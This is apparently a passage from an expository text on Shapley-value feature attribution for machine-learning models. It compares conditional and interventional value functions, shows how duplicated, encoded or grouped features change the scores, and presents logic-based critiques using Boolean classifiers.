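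*Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) describes more elaborate estimators. One weights every person in the data by their similarity to the person whose prediction is being explained. This worked well when up to about three features were known. With more, it was better to assume a distribution, such as the multivariate normal, and derive the averages from that. In the weighting method, a bandwidth determines how quickly a person's weight falls with distance. As the bandwidth grows, the weights become more equal and the scores approach the interventional ones, so this setting can move the result from one value function towards the other.

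Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, trained a neural network to predict the output of the model they were explaining from any subset of its features. They tested it on a random forest that used ten yes-or-no answers about other drugs to predict whether someone had taken LSD. With so few possible answers, they could also calculate the conditional averages directly. The network's mean squared error was 0.0441, close to the minimum possible, 0.0436. The interventional averages had an error of 0.0634. Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, object that a network flexible enough to fit its training data perfectly would reproduce the averages over exact matches. The scores would then be equal again, so this method too depends on the right amount of smoothing.

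### Setting an input and learning a fact

Even with perfect estimates, it isn't clear that a feature's score should depend on what the feature reveals about the others. In the clinic example, the average risk score was 42 among smokers, most of whom also have high blood pressure. If someone instead took patients' records at random, changed the entry for smoking to "yes" in each and ran the model, the average would be 30.

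Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that 30 is the right number. They start from the observation that a model's inputs cause its output. This is a claim about a computer program, not about bodies or diseases, so they distinguish a patient's actual blood pressure from the number entered in the model. To measure the effect of a cause, one sets it to a chosen value and leaves the other causes alone. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the notation do(X = x) for setting a variable in this way, as opposed to observing that it has the value x. Entering "yes" for smoking doesn't change the blood pressure entry, which keeps its usual distribution. The expected output is therefore

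E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ] = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

which is the interventional value function. The analyst doesn't need to know how smoking and blood pressure affect each other in the patient's body, because the argument concerns only what happens between the inputs and the output.

If this is right, the independence assumption that SHAP uses as an approximation already gives the correct quantity. Janzing and colleagues therefore consider attempts to improve the approximation, such as that of Aas and colleagues, a mistake.

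The model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ illustrates the difference between conditional and interventional Shapley values. Suppose the two features are always equal, and are 0 half the time and 1 half the time. At (1, 1), the output is 0.5 above its average. The conditional scores are 0.25 for each feature, while the interventional scores are 0.5 for x₁ and 0 for x₂.

Both sides also ran experiments, but these can't settle the dispute because they test how accurately a program computes a chosen quantity, not whether that quantity is the right one. Janzing and colleagues used linear models on simulated data and on smartphone measurements of human movement, and found that interventional scores had smaller errors. They defined the correct score as the coefficient times the feature's distance from its average, which is the interventional score. Aas and colleagues instead took the exact conditional scores as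 correct. In a linear model of three normally distributed features, all their methods were more accurate than Kernel SHAP, the standard algorithm that assumes independence, once the correlations exceeded 0.05.

The causal argument also doesn't ensure that every axiom that holds for v holds for f. Suppose f = x + y, where x and y are independent and each is either 1 or 2. If x is 2 for half the population and y is 2 for 90% of it, then at (2, 2) x scores 0.5 and y scores 0.1 under both the interventional and conditional rules. Sundararajan and Najmi count this as a failure of symmetry, since the model treats the two features identically. Janzing and colleagues reply that the rarer value contributes more to the output's deviation from its average. That is a fair reply if the goal is to explain the deviation, but it means accepting that the scores depend on the distribution of the data as well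 as on the model and the input.

### What an unused feature can reveal

Aas and colleagues want v(S) to resemble the model's output when only the features in S are known. The conditional expectation is the guess with the smallest expected squared error. By that standard, someone who knows only that a patient at the clinic smokes should guess 42, not 30. On this reading, a feature matters because knowing it helps an observer guess the model's output.

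Giving a score to a feature the model ignores can be useful in detecting discrimination. Kumar and colleagues cite work by Adler and colleagues, who hold that one can estimate a feature's information content by trying to predict it from the remaining features. The standard example is redlining, in which lenders refused loans to people in neighbourhoods where many residents belonged to a minority. A model that uses postcodes can have the same effect without using race. If x₁ is the postcode and x₂ the applicant's group in the example from Janzing and colleagues, the group's interventional score is zero, which is correct in that the program does not use the group. But every applicant's result still matches their group perfectly, and the conditional score of 0.25 reflects this.

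Sundararajan and Najmi draw the opposite lesson from conditional scores. If a fairness rule forbids a model from using a feature, such a score could lead an auditor to conclude that the model uses it when it doesn't. Both concerns are legitimate because a rule against using a feature is different from a rule against results that closely follow it.

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) used data from a US health survey of 25,535 people to train a linear model that predicts death within five years from age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference. The model did not use BMI, and BMI's interventional score was zero. When they included BMI among the players, its conditional scores were not zero, and the scores of the other four features became smaller. They suggest that an auditor could use this to find proxies for a protected trait,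 but acknowledge that other methods, such as checking correlations, can also find them.

Those methods may well be better for this purpose. In the postcode example, the average output is 1 for one group and 0 for the other, which fully describes the disparity. The conditional Shapley value of 0.25 is harder to interpret because it also averages over cases where the postcode is already known, and it would change if the auditor added other features related to the group.

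Frye and colleagues argue more generally, distinguishing a model's algebraic dependence on a feature, meaning whether the feature appears in the formula, from its dependence on the feature's information content. When x₁ and x₂ are always equal, the formulas f = x₁ and f = x₂ give the same output for every real person. The two formulas also have the same conditional scores, but their interventional scores are swapped between x₁ and x₂. A person affected by the predictions may not care which of the two features the model uses.

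If a model predicts as well as possible, conditional scores also show how much each feature helps to predict the outcome, because the model's average output given the known features is then the best prediction from those features alone. Frye and colleagues checked this on the LSD data by training a separate model on each of the 1,024 subsets of the ten features. The average gain in accuracy from adding each feature agreed with its conditional score in the single model. The conditional function can therefore replace refitting, but the objection from the regression example still applies, that an unused predictor gets credit for what it would add if better ones were missing.

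### Inputs that cannot exist

The interventional function avoids these problems by combining values from different people, but the combinations may be impossible. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a dataset with features x₁, x₂ and x₃ = x₁x₂. To calculate v for the first two features at the input (2, 3, 6), the analyst keeps 2 and 3 and draws the third value from the population. If this value is −0.5, the model has to produce an output for (2, 3, −0.5), an impossible case that its training gave it no information about. Kumar and colleagues cite Hooker and Mentch, who showed that methods of this kind are highly sensitive to how a model extrapolates to such inputs. Because the scores depend on this extrapolation, someone could also make them misleading.

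This problem doesn't affect the diabetes model because the model is linear. In a linear model, a feature's interventional score is always its coefficient times its distance from its average, however strange the combinations used to calculate it. That makes the diabetes example an easy case for the interventional side. Neural networks and tree ensembles are harder cases because their outputs away from the data are much less predictable.

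Frye and colleagues tested a case with a known answer. They generated 10,000 points with 20 features each. In 99% of the points, all the features were noisy readings of the same hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the remaining 1%, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. A tree-based detector learned to pick out these outliers perfectly. A correct explanation should give the five highest scores to the first five features, since they make the point unusual. The interventional scores failed this test for about a quarter of the outliers when there was little noise and for two thirds when there was more. The conditional scores failed far less often.

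The interventional scores fail because the rule fills in a point's missing features with values from another point. In about half of the cases, the two parts reflect different hidden values, so the combined point is an outlier even if it contains none of the five unusual readings. The test somewhat favours the conditional function, since the detector's only task is to detect broken correlations. But it shows that interventional scores can fail to explain a model that works perfectly on real data.

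Frye and colleagues found a similar problem with global importance. They trained a neural network to classify abalone, a type of sea snail, as younger or older than the median age. Its inputs were eight physical measurements, most of them closely related lengths and weights. They averaged each feature's local scores for the correct class, which should give that feature's share of the model's accuracy. One measurement got a large negative share with the interventional function, as though it had made the model worse, while the shares were positive with the conditional function.

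### The model or the data

Chen and colleagues argue that neither function is right in general. They describe interventional scores as "true to the model" and conditional scores as "true to the data", and give a case for each.

Chen and colleagues argue for the interventional function using loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site. They trained a logistic regression to predict default. For each applicant, they reset features to their average values one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring one, and measured how quickly the predicted risk fell. It fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This result was close to guaranteed, because resetting a feature changes the model's log odds by exactly that feature's interventional score. It still illustrates an advantage of the interventional function, since changing a feature the model doesn't use can't affect the lender's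 decision. The experiment doesn't test whether the average is the right comparison for an applicant.

The case for the conditional function comes from cancer research, where scientists use models to find genes worth testing. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a lasso and ranked the genes by their average absolute scores. The conditional ranking found more of the 40 genes. When several genes are closely correlated, a lasso tends to keep one and drop the others, and it may drop a gene that affects the response. Conditional scores spread the credit among the correlated genes, including those the lasso dropped.

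A simpler model shows how conditional scores spread credit between correlated features. Let f = x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃, where each feature has mean 0 and variance 1, and let the input be (1, 1, 1). The interventional scores are 1, 2 and 3. If x₂ and x₃ are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.8 and x₁ is independent of both, the conditional scores are 1, 2.4 and 2.6. As the correlation approaches 1, the conditional scores of x₂ and x₃ both approach 2.5.

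The choice of model, like the choice of scores, can spread credit among correlated features. Chen and colleagues also fitted an elastic net, a regression whose penalty tends to keep correlated features together. The elastic net's interventional scores identified about as many of the true genes as the lasso's conditional scores. Preparing the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop, while fitting the elastic net took seconds. A researcher interested in the data may therefore do better to change the model than the value function.

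The distinction helps with the diabetes model, which is also a lasso. Its coefficients for age and sex are zero, so the program doesn't use them. The penalty may have removed them because other features carry much of the same information, so they could still be related to the progression of diabetes. A conditional score for age misdescribes the program, but it may reasonably indicate that age is associated with what the program predicts. It isn't evidence that age affects the disease, which neither the model nor the value function can provide.

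### Attempts at a compromise

Yeh and colleagues wanted a value function that respects both the model and the data. They multiply the baseline function by p, the probability (or density) of the combined input:

v(S) = f(x_S, b_rest) × p(x_S, b_rest)

Impossible inputs have a probability of zero, so the model's output for them no longer matters. Yeh and colleagues prove that only this function satisfies the axioms they propose for v itself. One axiom requires the model's behaviour where there is almost no data to have little influence on v. The method also needs less computation than the conditional function. For a model that classified photographs, estimating p took 74 seconds of training, compared with almost 50 minutes for a network like the one Frye and colleagues used.

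The drawback is that the scores no longer explain the prediction. In the clinic, 40% of patients have both conditions and 10% have each condition alone. With the healthy patient as the baseline, the values of the coalitions are 0 for neither condition, 10 × 0.1 = 1 for smoking, 20 × 0.1 = 2 for blood pressure and 50 × 0.4 = 20 for both. Smoking scores 9.5 and blood pressure 10.5. These add up to 20, the risk score of 50 multiplied by the share of patients who have both conditions, so a doctor who asks why the score is 50 would find them hard to use.

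The experiments on photographs fit this interpretation. When Yeh and colleagues removed the highest-scoring pixels, choosing them by their own scores lowered the product of output and probability the most, but choosing them by ordinary baseline scores lowered the output itself the most. The compromise doesn't settle the original disagreement either. In the model f = x₁ with two identical features and a baseline of (0, 0), their method gives each feature 0.25, so the unused feature again gets half the credit.

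Another approach is to ask what causes what outside the computer. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) keeps the idea of an intervention but applies it to the real features instead of the model's inputs. When a feature joins, the absent features change only if it affects them. If two features are correlated because they share a cause, the results are the same as the interventional scores. If each feature affects the other, they are the same as the conditional scores. In the diabetes model, age could then get credit for raising blood pressure, while a serum measurement that merely shares a cause with BMI would get none. This is an attractive answer for someone interested in the disease, but it requires causal knowledge that the data alone rarely provide. (Frye and colleagues' earlier proposal uses such knowledge differently, to restrict the joining orders.)

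Later work has not settled on one function. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) says the debate over when to use each function is ongoing. The full title of *cc-Shapley* (2026) says that measuring multivariate feature importance "needs causal context". *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) computes both interventional and conditional scores for linear models on four prediction tasks with US census data. It explains the difference in Chen and colleagues' terms, truth to the model and truth to the data.

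### Absence has to be defined first

Chen and colleagues note that the dispute disappears when the features are independent, since the two functions then agree. They suggest rewriting models in terms of independent underlying factors, much as the disentangling method for regression does. Until that is possible, "interventional" also needs a further definition. Janzing and colleagues draw all the absent features from the same person, which preserves the correlations among them. Datta and colleagues' Quantitative Input Influence draws each one separately. Sundararajan and Najmi show that the difference matters, using the model x₁x₂ with features that are either both 0 or both 1, equally often. The average output is 0.5 if the features are drawn together and 0.25 if they are drawn separately. At (1, 1), each feature therefore scores 0.25 when they are drawn together and 0.375 when they are drawn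 separately.

Readers may not be able to tell which definition was used from the name of the software either. Kumar and colleagues classify the original version of Tree SHAP, an algorithm for tree-based models, as conditional, but Frye and colleagues found that its scores roughly followed the interventional ones.

Sundararajan and Najmi also prove that for any input and baseline, one can invent a population in which the conditional scores come as close as desired to the baseline scores. The methods differ in the population from which the analyst fills in the missing values. A feature's Shapley value is therefore undefined until the analyst specifies what it means for the feature to be absent. For a patient in the diabetes data, age can score zero, a tenth of the gap between the prediction and the average, or something else, and each number can be a correctly calculated Shapley value for the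 same model.

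## The same feature entered twice

After settling what it means for a feature to be absent, an analyst still has to decide what counts as a feature. The airlines that share an airport's bill exist before anyone divides it, but a model's features are columns that someone chose, and the same information can fill one column or several.

Kumar and colleagues examined the simplest case, a dataset with an exact copy of one feature. Suppose a hospital's program flags a patient only if two tests, A and B, are both positive. If 1 means positive and 0 means negative, the program computes f = A × B. Each test is positive for half of the patients, independently of the other. The output is 1 for a patient with two positive tests and 1/4 on average, so there is a difference of 3/4 to divide among the features.

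Under the conditional value function, v is 1/4 when neither result is known, 1/2 when one is known and 1 when both are. Each test adds 1/4 if it joins first and 1/2 if it joins second, so each has a Shapley value of 3/8.

Suppose the database has another column, C, that repeats the result of test B. Knowing either one is as good as knowing both.

| Joining order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
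| A, B, C | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 |
| B, A, C | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 |
| C, B, A | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 |
| *Average* | 5/12 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

The program flags the same patients as before, but test A now looks two and a half times as important as each column for test B. Adding the two columns gives test B a total of 1/3 instead of 3/8.

### Why the copy changes the other scores

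One would expect B and C to split the old score of 3/8 between them. They don't, because the copy also changes when A joins. With two features, A comes before B in half of the orders. With three, A comes before both B and C in only a third of them. In the equations that Kumar and colleagues derive, A's score changes from

φ_A = 1/2 × [v(A) − v(none)] + 1/2 × [v(A, B) − v(B)]

to

φ_A = 1/3 × [v(A) − v(none)] + 2/3 × [v(A, B) − v(B)]

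Subtracting the first from the second shows that A gains

1/6 × { [v(A, B) − v(B)] − [v(A) − v(none)] }

The part in braces is the Harsanyi dividend of A and B, the amount they produce jointly. Here it is 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4, so A gains 1/24. Because the total is fixed, the two columns for test B together lose 1/24.

If the dividend is zero, copying B doesn't change A's score. For example, in a program that adds two independent results, A and B score 1/2 each. Adding C, a copy of B, leaves A at 1/2 and gives B and C 1/4 each. The copies' total is right, but each copy looks half as important as A. If the dividend is negative, the copies together score more than B did alone. For example, if a program flags patients when *either* test is positive, A and B score 1/8 each for a patient with two positive results. Adding C changes all three scores to 1/12, so B and C together score 1/6.

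More copies make the distortion worse. With nine columns for test B, A would score 0.475 and each of the nine about 0.03.

The interventional value function gives a better result when the program reads only A and B, because C then scores zero and A and B each keep their score of 3/8. It doesn't always help when the program reads both copies. The formulas A × B × C and A × (B + C)/2 give the same output for every real patient, but the first has interventional scores of 1/3, 5/24 and 5/24, while the second leaves A at 3/8.

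Kumar and colleagues point out that this could affect a fairness audit. If B is a protected trait and C an innocent-looking feature that always matches it, an auditor who lists two features reports 3/8 for the trait, and an auditor who lists three reports 1/6. Both have calculated correctly, and both sets of scores satisfy all four axioms, because the axioms don't require scores from a two-player game to match those from a three-player game.

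### Splitting an airline

The same arithmetic applies to players in a game. In the runway example, airline C needed the longest runway and paid 8.5 million of the 12 million. Suppose it splits into two companies that both need the full runway. The first stretch now has four users, the second has three, and the last has two.

| | Airline A | Airline B | Airline C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three airlines | 1 | 2.5 | 8.5 |
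| Airline C splits in two | 0.75 | 1.75 | 4.75 + 4.75 = 9.5 |
| Airlines A and B merge | 3 (together) | | 9 |

Airline C's owners pay 1 million more if they split it, and airlines A and B together pay half a million less if they merge. Game theorists have studied such changes because players can choose to make them. *groupShapley* (Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas, 2021) mentions research on a Shapley value for groups, which examines which players gain by joining a group and which are stronger alone.

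An airport can also find out how many airlines there are. If airline C's two companies have one owner, the airport can treat them as one customer. If it charges by the landing, the split makes no difference, because the same planes land. The list of players depends on ownership or landings, but nothing comparable about the patient determines whether test B is one player or two. The second column may exist only because two departments kept separate records.

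Some features do have a natural identity, though. Age is one quantity however many columns record it, and an analyst who knows that C copies B can delete C. The problem is harder when columns overlap only in part, or when the input has no obvious division into features.

### Binning and encoding

Few analysts copy a column on purpose, but routine data preparation can have a similar effect. Some of it is harmless. Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel (2021) prove in *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models* that replacing a continuous feature with a smooth, reversible function of itself, such as age in months instead of years, doesn't change the conditional Shapley values, as long as the analyst rewrites the model to match.

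Encoding a category can change the scores because it changes the number of players. One-hot encoding gives each category its own column of zeros and ones, so test B would become "B positive" and "B negative". Each column determines the other, so under the conditional value function the scores are the same as with the copied feature, 5/12 for A and 1/6 for each B column. If the analyst encodes both tests this way, the two columns for each test add up to 3/8, so A scored higher than B only because the analyst had treated the tests differently.

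Analysts often add up the Shapley values of the columns that encode a categorical variable. Amoukou and colleagues show that this sum generally differs from the value the variable would get as a single player. In their simulation of a model with three continuous variables and one categorical variable, the two values often had opposite signs, and the continuous variables' values also changed when the columns were treated as one player.

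In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025), Hwang, Bell and colleagues measured such effects on US census data from Virginia. In one experiment, they grouped ages into bins, retrained a tree-based model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, and compared the SHAP scores. For some people, age moved by as many as 20 places in the ranking of features. When age had ranked first, it often fell three to five places. They also kept one model fixed and replaced each person's age with the median of one of 12 bins. For one person, age fell from first to fifth.

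The data have only eight features, five of them categorical, so a feature can shift 20 places only if the ranking counts the one-hot columns separately. Retraining also makes the shift harder to interpret, because a model trained on coarse age bins has less information about age and may actually rely on it less.

Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, found much more stable rankings. He trained a random forest on older census data and then, without retraining it, replaced ages with the midpoints of three, five or ten bins. To measure how much the scores vary by chance, he also reran SHAP several times on the original data. For a typical person, binning changed age's score by 2.4 to 59 times as much as rerunning did. Yet the three highest-ranked features typically stayed the same, and at most 5.8% of the predicted classes changed.

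Patel's results probably differ from those of Hwang and colleagues partly because of the list of players. Patel kept each categorical variable as one player, so there were 12 players instead of the 106 columns that the forest received. He also reports typical changes, while the change of 20 places was an extreme.

Patel points out that in any experiment with a fixed model, binning age before the model receives it is mathematically the same, for SHAP, as explaining the original model for a person with a different age. With three bins that each hold the same number of people, everyone aged 44 to 90 becomes 67. A 50-year-old's score *should* change if the model receives 67, so this sensitivity is partly a correct response to a different input. The copied test is a clearer example because copying it leaves every input and output unchanged.

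An analyst can also manipulate a feature's importance through the choice of categories. Hwang and colleagues merged White and Black people into one category for a model that predicts public health insurance, without retraining the model. The importance of race fell almost to zero, but for about 98% of people the scores still added up to the model's original decision.

### Words, patches and frames

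An analyst explaining a language model can score its tokens, which are often fragments of words, or score whole words or sentences. For an image, the analyst can score pixels, patches or whole objects. In *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words*, Pollard and Wray (2025) studied models that answer multiple-choice questions about videos, and scored whole words and whole video frames. They chose these units for the reader of the explanation rather than for the model, because they consider them the smallest that carry meaning for a person.

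Shapley values have been used to measure how much models use video compared with text. The number of players matters most for the video, because neighbouring frames are often nearly identical. Suppose a model gives the right answer only if it has the question and at least one of ten interchangeable frames. If the whole video is one player, the question and the video score 1/2 each. If every frame is a player, a frame adds something only when the question has joined and no other frame has. The question then scores 10/11, and the ten frames share 1/11. Someone could easily conclude that the model barely uses the video, although it can't answer without it.

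Pollard and Wray summarize their scores in two ways. One adds up the sizes of all the scores for the video, the question and the answer options, and the other averages them over the frames or words. On a set of first-person videos, an early model called FrozenBiLM, which received ten frames, gave these shares:

| | Video | Question | Answer options |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sum of the scores' sizes | 9% | 33% | 58% |
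| Average size per frame or word | 31% | 46% | 23% |

Summing the Shapley values within each input makes the answer options matter most and the video hardly at all, while averaging them puts the question first and the video second. For a newer model that received up to 180 frames, the video contributed strongly in total, but the typical frame contributed very little.

In the example with interchangeable frames, the video's share of the averages falls from 50% with one frame to about 1% with ten, so these measures depend on the length of the video, although Pollard and Wray present them as independent of it. Sums can err in the other direction, as they acknowledge, because the sizes of many small scores can add up to a large number. Their conclusion that the models underuse video may still be right. They cite Deng and colleagues, who found that models blindly follow the text when it conflicts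 with the image, and that evidence doesn't depend on how anyone counts the players.

### Scoring groups

The most direct remedy is to treat a group of columns as a single player. If B and C are grouped, the game has two players again and each test scores 3/8. Amoukou and colleagues recommend this for the columns of an encoded variable, and Jullum and colleagues recommend grouping more widely. Grouping also reduces computation. For 50 features in five groups, the number of terms in the Shapley formula falls by a factor of more than 10 trillion.

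Jullum and colleagues prove that a group's score equals the sum of its members' scores if the groups are independent of one another and the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each group. The program A × B fails the second condition. When the group's score and the sum differ, Jullum and colleagues see no reason to prefer the sum, because it isn't a proper Shapley value of the game between groups. But each score in the sum is a proper Shapley value of the game between individual features, and Shapley's theorem applies equally to both games, so the preference for groups has to come from knowledge that certain columns belong together.

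The analyst knows that one-hot columns belong together, having created them from one variable. Grouping other features takes judgment. A model of house prices might have groups for the building, its luxuries, its location and its surroundings, or an analyst might group features by how strongly they are correlated. Jullum and colleagues accept that there is no gold standard for grouping and suggest trying several groupings.

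Grouping features can change their scores even when none is a copy of another. Suppose the hospital's program required three independent positive tests. Each would score 7/24, or about 0.29. If the analyst grouped the second and third because the same laboratory runs them, the first test's score would rise to 5/16, or about 0.31.

Grouping also leaves the columns in a group without separate scores. In 1977 the game theorist Guillermo Owen proposed a rule that provides them. The *Owen value* averages only over orders in which the members of a group join one after another. In the hospital example, A can join before or after B and C but not between them, which rules out the orders B, A, C and C, A, B. Test A then scores 3/8, and B and C score 3/16 each. The members' scores add up to the score the group would get as one player, so copying a column within its own group doesn't change any scores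 outside it. Owen had in mind players who agree to bargain as a bloc, such as parties in an alliance. When the players are columns, the analyst still has to choose the groups.

### Using causal knowledge

Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, object to the symmetry axiom when one feature determines another. They argue that if B causes C, one might want to give B all the credit. Their method averages only over orders in which known causes join before their effects. It keeps the other three axioms, and an analyst can use it with partial causal knowledge.

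If the analyst knows only that B causes C, three orders in the first table remain: A, B, C; B, A, C; and B, C, A. Column C scores zero, as intended. But B scores 1/3 and A still scores 5/12, because A comes after B in two of the three orders. Kumar and colleagues write that a redundant feature would leave the other scores unchanged under this method. In this example, that is true only if the analyst also requires C to join after A.

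Asymmetric Shapley values can be useful when the order in which features join is well founded. Frye and colleagues trained a model to predict income from census data and let age, sex, race and native country join before features such as education and marital status. Sex had a small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, since it carries information about many of the later features. They also applied the method to one-second brain recordings of 178 time steps, where each step repeats much of what came before. Ordinary Shapley values spread the credit across the whole recording, while asymmetric values concentrated it in the opening steps. The later steps also contained evidence of a seizure, but they added little to the evidence from the earlier ones.

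Frye and colleagues warn that a domain expert should check any causal claim before an analyst uses it. Claiming that one feature influences another can change the scores even if that influence doesn't exist. *Causal Shapley Values* gives the example of a model that computes the exclusive-or of two independent features. When the output is 1, each feature scores 1/4, but declaring that the first precedes the second changes the scores to 0 and 1/2.

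Causal Shapley values avoid this jump because they keep every joining order and put the causal knowledge into the value function. However, they can give different scores to two programs that flag the same patients. Suppose B causes C. Setting C to 1 then gives no information about B, so if the program reads B, C scores zero and A and B score 3/8 each. If the program reads C instead, setting either B or C to 1 makes C equal to 1, and the scores are again 5/12 for A and 1/6 each for B and C.

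| Method | A | B | C | What the analyst needs to know |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conditional Shapley value | 5/12 | 1/6 | 1/6 | How the features are distributed |
| B and C as one player | 3/8 | 3/8 (together) | | That B and C belong together |
| Owen value | 3/8 | 3/16 | 3/16 | That B and C belong together |
| Asymmetric, B before C | 5/12 | 1/3 | 0 | That B causes C |
| Asymmetric, C last | 3/8 | 3/8 | 0 | A reason to place C after A as well |
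| Causal, program reads B | 3/8 | 3/8 | 0 | That B causes C, and which column the program reads |
| Causal, program reads C | 5/12 | 1/6 | 1/6 | That B causes C, and which column the program reads |

All the methods below the first row also need the distribution of the features. If the analyst can't put some features in causal order, causal Shapley values also require the analyst to judge whether those features are correlated because they share a cause or because they influence one another.

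*Causal Shapley Values* illustrates the method with a model of daily bike rentals in Washington, D.C. The model's features include both the temperature and the "feeling temperature", which largely repeats it. The analysts placed the season before the weather, which is uncontroversial, but admitted they had no idea how to represent the relations among the weather features. They treated these features as influencing one another, so the two temperatures share credit much as B and C do, and deleting one could still change the season's score.

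## A Boolean classifier where Shapley values and logic disagree

Copied columns and missing features are hard to handle partly because real data are messy. A Boolean classifier, a program whose inputs and output are all yes or no, avoids most of that mess. If it has only a few features, an analyst can list every possible input and calculate the Shapley values exactly. Even these exact values can disagree with a simple logical test of which features a decision depended on.

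Suppose an office door opens for everyone by day, but at night only for people with a badge. Feature 1 is 1 if the person has a badge, and feature 2 is 1 if it is night. The output is 1 if the door opens, so it is 0 only at (0, 1). Someone with a badge arrives at night, so the input is (1, 1) and the output is 1.

### Features that guarantee an output

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, start from sets of features whose values guarantee the output. A set S guarantees the output for input x if

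f(z) = f(x) for every input z that has the same values as x on S.

If S guarantees the output and no smaller part of S does, S is an *abductive explanation*. It amounts to a rule with no unnecessary conditions, such as "if the person has a badge, the door opens". A feature is *relevant* to a prediction if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation, and irrelevant otherwise. The badge alone guarantees that the door opens, so it is relevant and the time of day is irrelevant.

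One can also look for the smallest sets of features that someone could change to get a different output. A feature belongs to one of these sets exactly when it belongs to an abductive explanation. An irrelevant feature is therefore never needed to keep the output or to change it.

To calculate Shapley values, Huang and Marques-Silva treat all inputs as equally likely. This makes the features independent, so the conditional and interventional value functions are equal.

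| Known features | Average output |
| --- | --- |
| None | 3/4 |
| Badge | 1 |
| Night | 1/2 |
| Both | 1 |

The badge adds 1/4 if it joins first and 1/2 if it joins second, so it scores 3/8. Night subtracts 1/4 if it joins first and changes nothing if it joins second, so it scores −1/8, although it is irrelevant. Unlike the unused features in the diabetes model, the time of day affects this program's output, but only for people without a badge.

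A four-feature function from *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) shows a worse mismatch. It is equivalent to a rule for approving purchases in which an ordinary purchase needs the approval of both manager A and manager B, and an urgent one needs only the approval of whichever manager is on duty. Suppose a purchase is urgent, B is on duty and both managers say no.

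| Feature | Relevant? | Shapley value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A says no | Yes | −1/8 |
| B says no | Yes | −1/3 |
| The purchase is urgent | No | 1/12 |
| B is on duty | Yes | 0 |

The two abductive explanations are that both managers say no, and that B says no and is on duty. Urgency is in neither, because B's refusal blocks the purchase whether B decides alone or together with A. Yet urgency has a positive score, since half of all possible urgent requests succeed and only a quarter of ordinary ones do. The duty roster is relevant, but it scores zero because its contributions cancel, as they do for exclusive-or. Learning that B is on duty raises the expected output if only A's refusal is known, and lowers it by the same amount if only B's is known.

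### How common the mismatches are

Huang and Marques-Silva searched all Boolean functions of four features for mismatches. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) extended their original list from four mismatches to seven. The table gives the share of the 65,534 non-constant functions in which each mismatch occurs for at least one input. "Larger" means larger in absolute value.

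| Mismatch | Share of functions |
| --- | --- |
| An irrelevant feature has a non-zero score | 99.67% |
| An irrelevant feature has a larger score than a relevant one | 61.72% |
| An irrelevant feature's score has the same sign as a relevant one's | 55.03% |
| A relevant feature scores zero | 11.90% |
| An irrelevant feature has a larger score than a relevant one, with the same sign | 11.65% |
| A relevant feature scores zero while an irrelevant one does not | 3.96% |
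| An irrelevant feature has the largest score of all | 1.90% |

The first figure is not very surprising, because most functions depend on a feature for some inputs but not for others, as the door depends on the time of day. When such a feature is irrelevant to a prediction, its Shapley value is still nonzero unless its contributions happen to cancel.

A function counts if a mismatch occurs on even one of its 16 inputs. Serious mismatches are much rarer across the million or so individual predictions. An irrelevant feature has the largest score in 1,664 of them, or 0.16%, and a larger score than some relevant feature in at most about 10%.

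The disagreement also occurs in classifiers trained on data. Huang and Marques-Silva trained decision trees on six datasets with six to ten yes-or-no features. Depending on the dataset, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one in 3% to 59% of predictions, though no relevant feature scored exactly zero. They also found that the SHAP software ranked the features in the same order as the exact Shapley values in only 3.5% of 3,200 predictions. This mismatch is an error in SHAP's estimates, separate from any objection to the exact values.

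The *Refutation* paper proves that mismatches are also possible with many features. For every number of features from four upwards, some function gives an irrelevant feature the largest score. For every odd number from three upwards, some function gives a relevant feature a score of zero. For every even number from four upwards, some function gives a relevant feature a score of zero and an irrelevant feature a non-zero score.

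The proof for odd numbers of features uses a switch like the duty roster. It copies any non-constant function onto a new set of features and adds a switch that selects which of the two copies produces the output. When both copies receive the same values, the switch's Shapley value is zero, because its contribution to each coalition cancels its contribution to the coalition with the two copies' features swapped. The switch is still relevant, because the selected copy's features guarantee the output only if the switch is also fixed.

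These theorems prove that such functions exist but don't show that they are common. With four features, the proof gives a lower bound of two functions where a relevant feature has a Shapley value of zero and an irrelevant one has a nonzero value, while the search found 2,592. As the number of features grows, the lower bound's share of all functions approaches zero. Huang and Marques-Silva call their bounds loose and leave the true frequencies to future research.

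### From disallowed coalitions to a new value function

Marques-Silva and Huang attribute the problem to using a measure designed for games to explain classifiers. In a game, they argue, all coalitions are acceptable, but some sets of features should not count when assigning importance. Their earlier paper had identified the coalitions responsible. Once a coalition guarantees the output, adding another feature can't change the average output, so every non-zero contribution comes from joining a coalition that doesn't guarantee it. In the door example, night's entire score comes from the case where the badge's value is unknown.

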